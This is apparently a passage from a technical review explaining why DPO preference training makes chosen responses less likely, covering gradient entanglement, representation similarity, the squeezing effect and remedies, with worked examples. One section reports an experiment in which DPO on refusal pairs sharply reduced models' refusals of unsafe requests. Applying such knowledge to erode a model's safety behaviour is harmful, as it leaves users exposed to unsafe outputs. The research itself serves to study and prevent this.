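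It is also a statement about an average, so individual responses can still become more likely. In the two-token example with $\beta=1$, the optimal policy's log ratios are 0.760 for AA, −1.240 for AB and −0.240 for BA and BB. Their mean under the uniform reference is −0.240, as (18) requires, but the best response, AA, is more than twice as likely as it was under the reference.

Chosen responses are better than average, so their probability should fall by less. Suppose we draw both responses in each pair independently from the reference and label them with the Bradley-Terry model. At the optimum, the average log ratio is about −0.03 for chosen responses and about −0.45 for rejected ones. If we remove pairs in which both responses are the same, the chosen average becomes +0.04, so its sign depends on how the dataset was built.

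Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first changes this. If the new reference matches the distribution of chosen responses in the first version of the dataset (AA 36%, AB 14%, BA and BB 25% each), the average log ratio of the chosen responses at the new optimum is −0.21. Rafailov and colleagues have this case in mind, and their conclusion is right for it.

The prediction doesn't include how far the chosen responses should fall. At the optimum, the log ratio of a response is its reward minus $V(x)$, by equation (4). A chosen response should therefore lose probability if its reward is below the soft value of the prompt, even if it beat something worse. This happens to BA when annotators choose it over AB. But $V(x)$ can't exceed the highest available reward, so the best response to a prompt never loses probability at the optimum. For the same reason, the average implicit reward of the reference's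 responses can't fall by more than the gap between the best reward and the average one.

That limit is in units of reward, so when $\beta$ is small it corresponds to a large change in probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the average of −0.86 in the two-token example means that the log-probability falls by 8.6 on average. A typical response becomes about 5,500 times less likely, while AA goes to nearly 100%. A steep fall on a training chart therefore doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. To call it excessive, we would need to know $\beta$ and the size of the reward gaps, or see the best response itself become less likely.

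The curves without supervised fine-tuning are a weaker test than they look. That run used a pretrained model as its reference, and human summaries are not typical of what such a model writes. Equation (18) therefore doesn't constrain the summaries' implicit reward, so it allows the reward to rise but doesn't predict that it will.

### When the two gradients pull together

The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one go through the same parameters. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out what this does to each response. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, one step changes them by

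$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)\approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)\approx C\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\|g_l\|^2\big),\tag{19}$$

where $C>0$ depends on the learning rate, $\beta$ and the current margin. The chosen response falls if the inner product of the two gradients is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$. They call this dependence gradient entanglement.

For example, suppose $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Their inner product is 1.2, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $-0.2C$ and that of the rejected response by $-2.8C$. Both responses become less likely, even though the margin between them grows. Yuan and colleagues report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one in practice, which makes it easier for both responses to become less likely than for both to become more likely.

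Equation (19) applies to any small gradient step on any model, so it describes the drop in probability more than it explains it. It leaves open why the gradients of a good and a bad response would point the same way. One answer is that the responses share most of their words. Pal and colleagues proposed this in the 2024 paper that introduced the Smaug models, after seeing chosen responses lose probability in datasets of nearly identical pairs. Yuan and colleagues analyze the same case token by token.

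Suppose the two responses differ in one word in the middle. The words before it have the same prefixes in both responses, so their gradients cancel and their probabilities don't change. The chosen version of the differing word becomes more likely. The words after it are the same in both responses but follow different prefixes. Training pushes the probability of each of these words up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one, and the two probabilities tend to move together. If the model gives a word a lower probability after the rejected prefix, the downward push is stronger.

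Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, and the next word has a probability of 0.9 after the chosen prefix and 0.8 after the rejected one. Assume also that the logits at the two positions change by the same amount. The word's log-probability in the chosen response then changes by −0.02, in units of the step size. If the two differing words started out equally likely, the log-probability of the chosen one rises by 1 in the same units. The whole chosen response therefore becomes less likely only if more than 50 such words follow the difference.

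Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of short texts. The chosen response became more likely when each response was a single word, "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when both responses had the same short ending, and less likely still when the shared ending was longer ("sentiment based on my judgement"). The gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" had a negative inner product, while the gradients for some of the shared words had a cosine similarity close to 1.

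The theory correctly predicts the order of the results, but it doesn't explain why the chosen response became less likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that in the runs where this happened, the inner product never exceeded the threshold in (19). They suggest that the first-order approximation is too loose.

### Similar representations

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement". They show that it can occur even when a model is trained with DPO on one prompt and one pair of single-token answers. The prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The table gives the probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point, averaged over ten choices of prompt.

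| Model | Preferred over rejected | Before | Lowest | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 | 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | "No" after a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
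| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

A model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" can thus end up answering "Yes".

The explanation is in the output layer, where a token's logit is the inner product of its output weights and the prompt's hidden embedding. Training on a pair moves that embedding in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights, which also raises the logit of every other token whose weights point in that direction.

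Suppose each word's output weight is a single number, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the hidden value, because −1 minus −2 is +1. Each unit of increase lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, but raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, so the model learns the preference while moving toward the opposite answer. Real output weights have thousands of dimensions, but words with similar meanings have similar weights, so subtracting one from the other can remove the meaning they share.

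Yuan and colleagues prove that the chosen token must become more likely in the single-token case. This is compatible with the prediction that chosen responses become less likely, because their proof keeps the hidden embedding fixed and trains only the output weights. Each step therefore changes only the weights of the two tokens in the pair.

These runs are hard to reconcile with the 2024 explanation. The models had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, but Razin and colleagues found similar falls in base models that had none. The exact optimum can't explain the falls either, because if "Yes" is among the best answers, its log ratio there can't be negative, even if several spellings are equally good. For Llama-3-8B, a fall from 0.99 to 0.03 therefore comes from the path training takes through the network's parameters, and equation (18) only gives the size of the fall.

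For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition in (19), with summed embeddings in place of gradients. A high score should accompany a large fall in the likelihood of the chosen response.

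Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a model on each subset. The likelihood of the chosen responses fell more in subsets with higher scores, and it rose in the subset with the lowest scores. They repeated the test with edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had linked to the drop in likelihood. Edit distance did not predict this drop, and the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset ranked this way.

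This is the most direct comparison between two of the explanations, and it favours similar representations over similar wording. It doesn't refute the shared-endings explanation, because ordinary chat data contain few pairs that differ in one word. The high-scoring pairs also often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one. This is less interesting, because hidden embeddings at different positions nearly always have a positive inner product, so a longer rejected response raises the score regardless of its content.

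### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) examines how training that lowers the probability of an unlikely response affects other responses. A gradient step on the logits that lowers one token's probability reduces that token's logit and raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely token gets the largest increase. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the unlikely tokens have lost probability.

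Suppose four tokens have the probabilities in the first row below, and one step of size 1 pushes down the last of them.

| | Top token | Second | Third | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| After | 68% | 25% | 6% | 0.2% |

The rejected token had a probability of only 1% before the step, but the top token gained eight percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came from the two middle tokens, which the step did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It gets stronger as DPO continues to make the rejected token less likely.

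DPO also pushes the chosen response up. When the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prefix, the effects of the two pushes on the other logits cancel exactly, so squeezing can't explain the single-token results as long as the hidden embedding stays fixed. Squeezing matters after the responses diverge, because the two pushes then act on different prefixes. Ren and Sutherland leave the interaction of the two pushes to future work.

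They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During training they tracked the probabilities of many other responses to the same prompts, such as paraphrases, answers to different questions and random sentences. All of these probabilities fell during DPO. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself, and paraphrases of the rejected response lost it faster still.

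To find out where the probability had gone, they recorded the probability of the model's top token at every position in each chosen response. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. The model now gave much more probability to the tokens it already ranked as most likely, which would also make its output more repetitive.

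Ren and Sutherland also ran zero, one or ten epochs of supervised fine-tuning before DPO. After more fine-tuning, the responses lost probability faster once DPO began. Rafailov and colleagues would expect a difference of this kind, because longer fine-tuning makes the reference more like the chosen data. The squeezing explanation also predicts it, because fine-tuning concentrates the model's predictions. The 2024 comparison of runs with and without fine-tuning therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. The falls in the probability of random sentences and of answers to other questions favour squeezing, since equation (18) doesn't cover them.

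Ren's later *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds evidence for an effect that lowers the probability of all responses late in training, when the rejected ones have become very unlikely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) finds the effect in models that take images as well as text, and attributes it to easy negatives, meaning rejected responses that the model already ranks low. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ in the DPO gradient is supposed to remove the influence of pairs with easy negatives, but it often doesn't shrink enough to do so.

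### A loss without a unique answer

All these mechanisms matter more because, with a finite dataset, the loss usually doesn't eventually pull the chosen responses' probabilities back up. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each response appears in only one pair, with one label, and has its own parameter. Each chosen response has then won its only comparison, so the DPO loss keeps widening the margin and never reaches a minimum, as with the maths data in the comparisons with Bellman losses.

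A policy gets close to the lowest possible DPO loss whenever it makes the rejected responses far less likely than the chosen ones. For example, two policies have the same loss, for any $\beta$ and any reference, if both write the chosen response a million times as often as the rejected one. This holds even if one policy writes the chosen response 90% of the time and the other writes it once in a million attempts and almost always produces text that appears nowhere in the data. A larger $\beta$ can slow the approach to such a solution, but Fisch and colleagues point out that it doesn't change which policies minimize the loss.

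This shows which policies the loss permits, not which one training reaches. If every response had its own parameter, gradient steps on a pair would raise the probability of the chosen response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a response gains probability if it wins its comparisons more often than the current model implies. A chosen response that appears only once has won every comparison, so by this rule it should gain probability. Its probability can fall only if responses share parameters.

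Fisch and colleagues show this with a bag-of-words model, which draws every word independently from one distribution. Suppose the vocabulary is "very", "good", "bad" and "film", all equally likely at first, and annotators prefer "very good film" to "very bad film". "Very" and "film" appear in both responses, so their parameters never change. Training raises the parameter for "good" and lowers the one for "bad" by the same amount.

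| Change in the two parameters | "very good film" | "very bad film" | "good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 0.02% | 47% |

The chosen response first gains probability, then loses it to a string that repeats the one word distinguishing the chosen response from the rejected one. Fisch and colleagues prove that probability always moves toward strings of this kind, and that the chosen response loses the most when it closely resembles the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland's curves show the same rise and fall in real training, although language models are not bag-of-words models. *ACPO* (2026) reports that in its vision-language models, the implicit reward of the chosen responses rose early and dropped markedly after step 1,000.

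That shape fits the 2024 explanation poorly. If the chosen responses were samples from the reference, their average would be below zero from the first update. An early rise means that they differ from the reference's output, so (18) no longer determines how their likelihood changes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) shows the same kind of freedom in a small decision tree. Each state offers three actions, and every path ends after a few steps, so one can track the probability of every path. A recurrent network was trained first on three demonstrations and then on one preference between two of those paths. DPO and two related losses all moved a large share of the probability to paths that were in neither the demonstrations nor the preference.

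DPO's results varied a lot between runs, and in some runs the preferred path kept much of its probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the loss has many solutions. The variation also means that we can't use one preference in a tiny tree to predict how much probability would shift in a language model, or where it would go.

### Which explanation fits which observation

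| Explanation | What it explains best | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| KL identity | The average falls when the reference has learned the chosen responses | Early rises, and falls of the best answer |
| Shared words after a difference | Longer shared endings give larger falls | Single-token falls, and the failure of edit distance as a predictor |
| Similar hidden representations | Which pairs cause falls, and why "Yes" can replace "No" | Which responses gain when answers are long |
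| Squeezing | The model's top tokens gain while other tracked responses fall | Single-token falls |
| Underdetermined loss | Nothing in the loss brings the chosen responses back | Why training goes to one solution and not another |

Most of these explanations are compatible. The loss does not fix how likely the chosen responses are, and the network's shared parameters determine whether that likelihood rises or falls. The KL identity holds whichever of the other mechanisms is at work.

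*DPO-Shift* (2025) adds that chosen and rejected responses also lose probability on test prompts. The fall therefore extends beyond the training responses, and an explanation based on the underdetermined loss must also assume that the model generalises in the wrong direction. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the upward push on chosen responses from the downward push on rejected ones. Early in training, the upward push contributes most to learning and the downward push acts against it. Later their roles reverse. The paper suggests that the downward push may partly explain why DPO generalises better than supervised fine-tuning. If so, removing it entirely would be a poor way to prevent the fall in probability.

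Most of the recent studies propose a remedy and compare it with plain DPO. This is weak evidence about causes, since a method that keeps the chosen responses from becoming less likely will do so whatever the cause of the decline. Sampling fresh responses from the reference during training, and recording the average log ratio for both these and the chosen responses, would take less work and be more informative. By (18), the average for the fresh responses is exactly $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. If the average for the chosen responses falls by the same amount, they behave like any other output of the reference. A larger fall would mean that similar representations or squeezing must be lowering the likelihood of the chosen responses in particular.

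### When a fall does harm

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the fall in likelihood with output quality. They trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries with seven values of $\beta$, and GPT-4 judged the results. As the implicit reward of held-out chosen summaries fell, the win rate first rose and then dropped. They conclude that decreasing likelihoods "are even necessary for improvement".

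The decrease is "necessary" only in the sense of (18). A model must differ from its reference to improve, and if the reference has learned the chosen summaries, any difference lowers their average log-probability. The hump shows that moving some distance from the reference helps and moving too far hurts, but not that making good summaries less likely is itself useful.

Whether the fall matters depends on which responses gain probability instead. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse. A shift from "Yes" to "yes", for example, is harmless. They also note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, so the fall is probably benign in much ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues add that any fall is undesirable when the chosen responses are close to ideal, as with correct solutions or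 answers from a stronger model.

The clearest harm so far is in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models, generated two responses to each of a set of unsafe requests, and marked refusals as preferred over compliance. Both models already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and the researchers ranked those using scores from a separate reward model. After DPO on these pairs, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop on test prompts was similar.

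This training was meant only to make the models refuse. A pair of refusals shows which wording is better, but not whether to refuse. Comparing the two lowered the probability of both, and that probability went to compliant answers. Training only on pairs of refusals, or only on pairs of compliant answers, also reduced refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still treats this result as a problem to solve.

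### Remedies

The most common remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards the model for keeping the chosen responses likely. Pal and colleagues' version, DPOP, penalizes the model only when the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with different losses on the Reddit summaries, the chosen summaries became less likely under DPO but more likely under DPOP and three other losses with such a term.

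The identity implies that if the reference has learned the chosen responses, their average log ratio at the exact optimum is negative. A term that prevents any fall in their probability therefore moves the solution away from that optimum. In the two-token example, BA should lose probability even when it is the chosen response. Such a term may still be useful, because the probabilities in a real model can fall much further than the optimum requires.

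Fisch and colleagues propose adding $\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ to the DPO loss. By (18), this directly penalizes the average fall in log-probability on the reference's responses. Apart from a constant, the KL term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on samples from the reference. They also propose training an explicit reward model first and using its scores in the squared pairwise loss based on (13). The scores are finite, so the margin has a finite target and stops growing when it gets there. In tests on summaries and chat data, these methods did about as well as DPO on unbiased preferences and clearly better when the preferences were spuriously correlated with length.

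Filtering the data can help more than changing the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term to the loss and training on the full dataset. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the rates. The filter mostly removes pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, so part of the gain may come from having labels that concern refusal. Keeping only pairs in which one response refuses and the other complies might work as well.

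Ren and Sutherland suggest including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning. DPO then no longer pushes down text that is already unlikely, so squeezing should be weaker. In their test, the likelihood of the other responses did fall more slowly. The table gives the resulting model's win rate against a model with ordinary fine-tuning, according to two judges.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude 3 as judge |
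|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The model is slightly worse after training on bad answers, as expected, but better after DPO. How much better differs between the two judges' scores.

Another group of methods changes the balance between the two pushes. Yuan and colleagues propose dividing each gradient by its length. By the reasoning behind (19), the log-probability of the chosen response then changes in proportion to $\|g_w\|(1-\cos\theta)$, which is never negative, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. *ACPO* limits the pressure on the chosen response, so that most of the training acts on the rejected one. The implicit reward of its chosen responses rose by about 8.5 and stayed there, with a slightly larger margin than under DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*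 changes the optimiser instead of the loss, on the theory that downward pushes grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in the objective with other measures of distance from the reference. This matters for the token-level reading because the log-sum-exp in the soft value and the telescoping of the log ratios both come from the KL penalty. With a different measure, the per-token log ratio would in general no longer be a soft advantage, even at the exact optimum.
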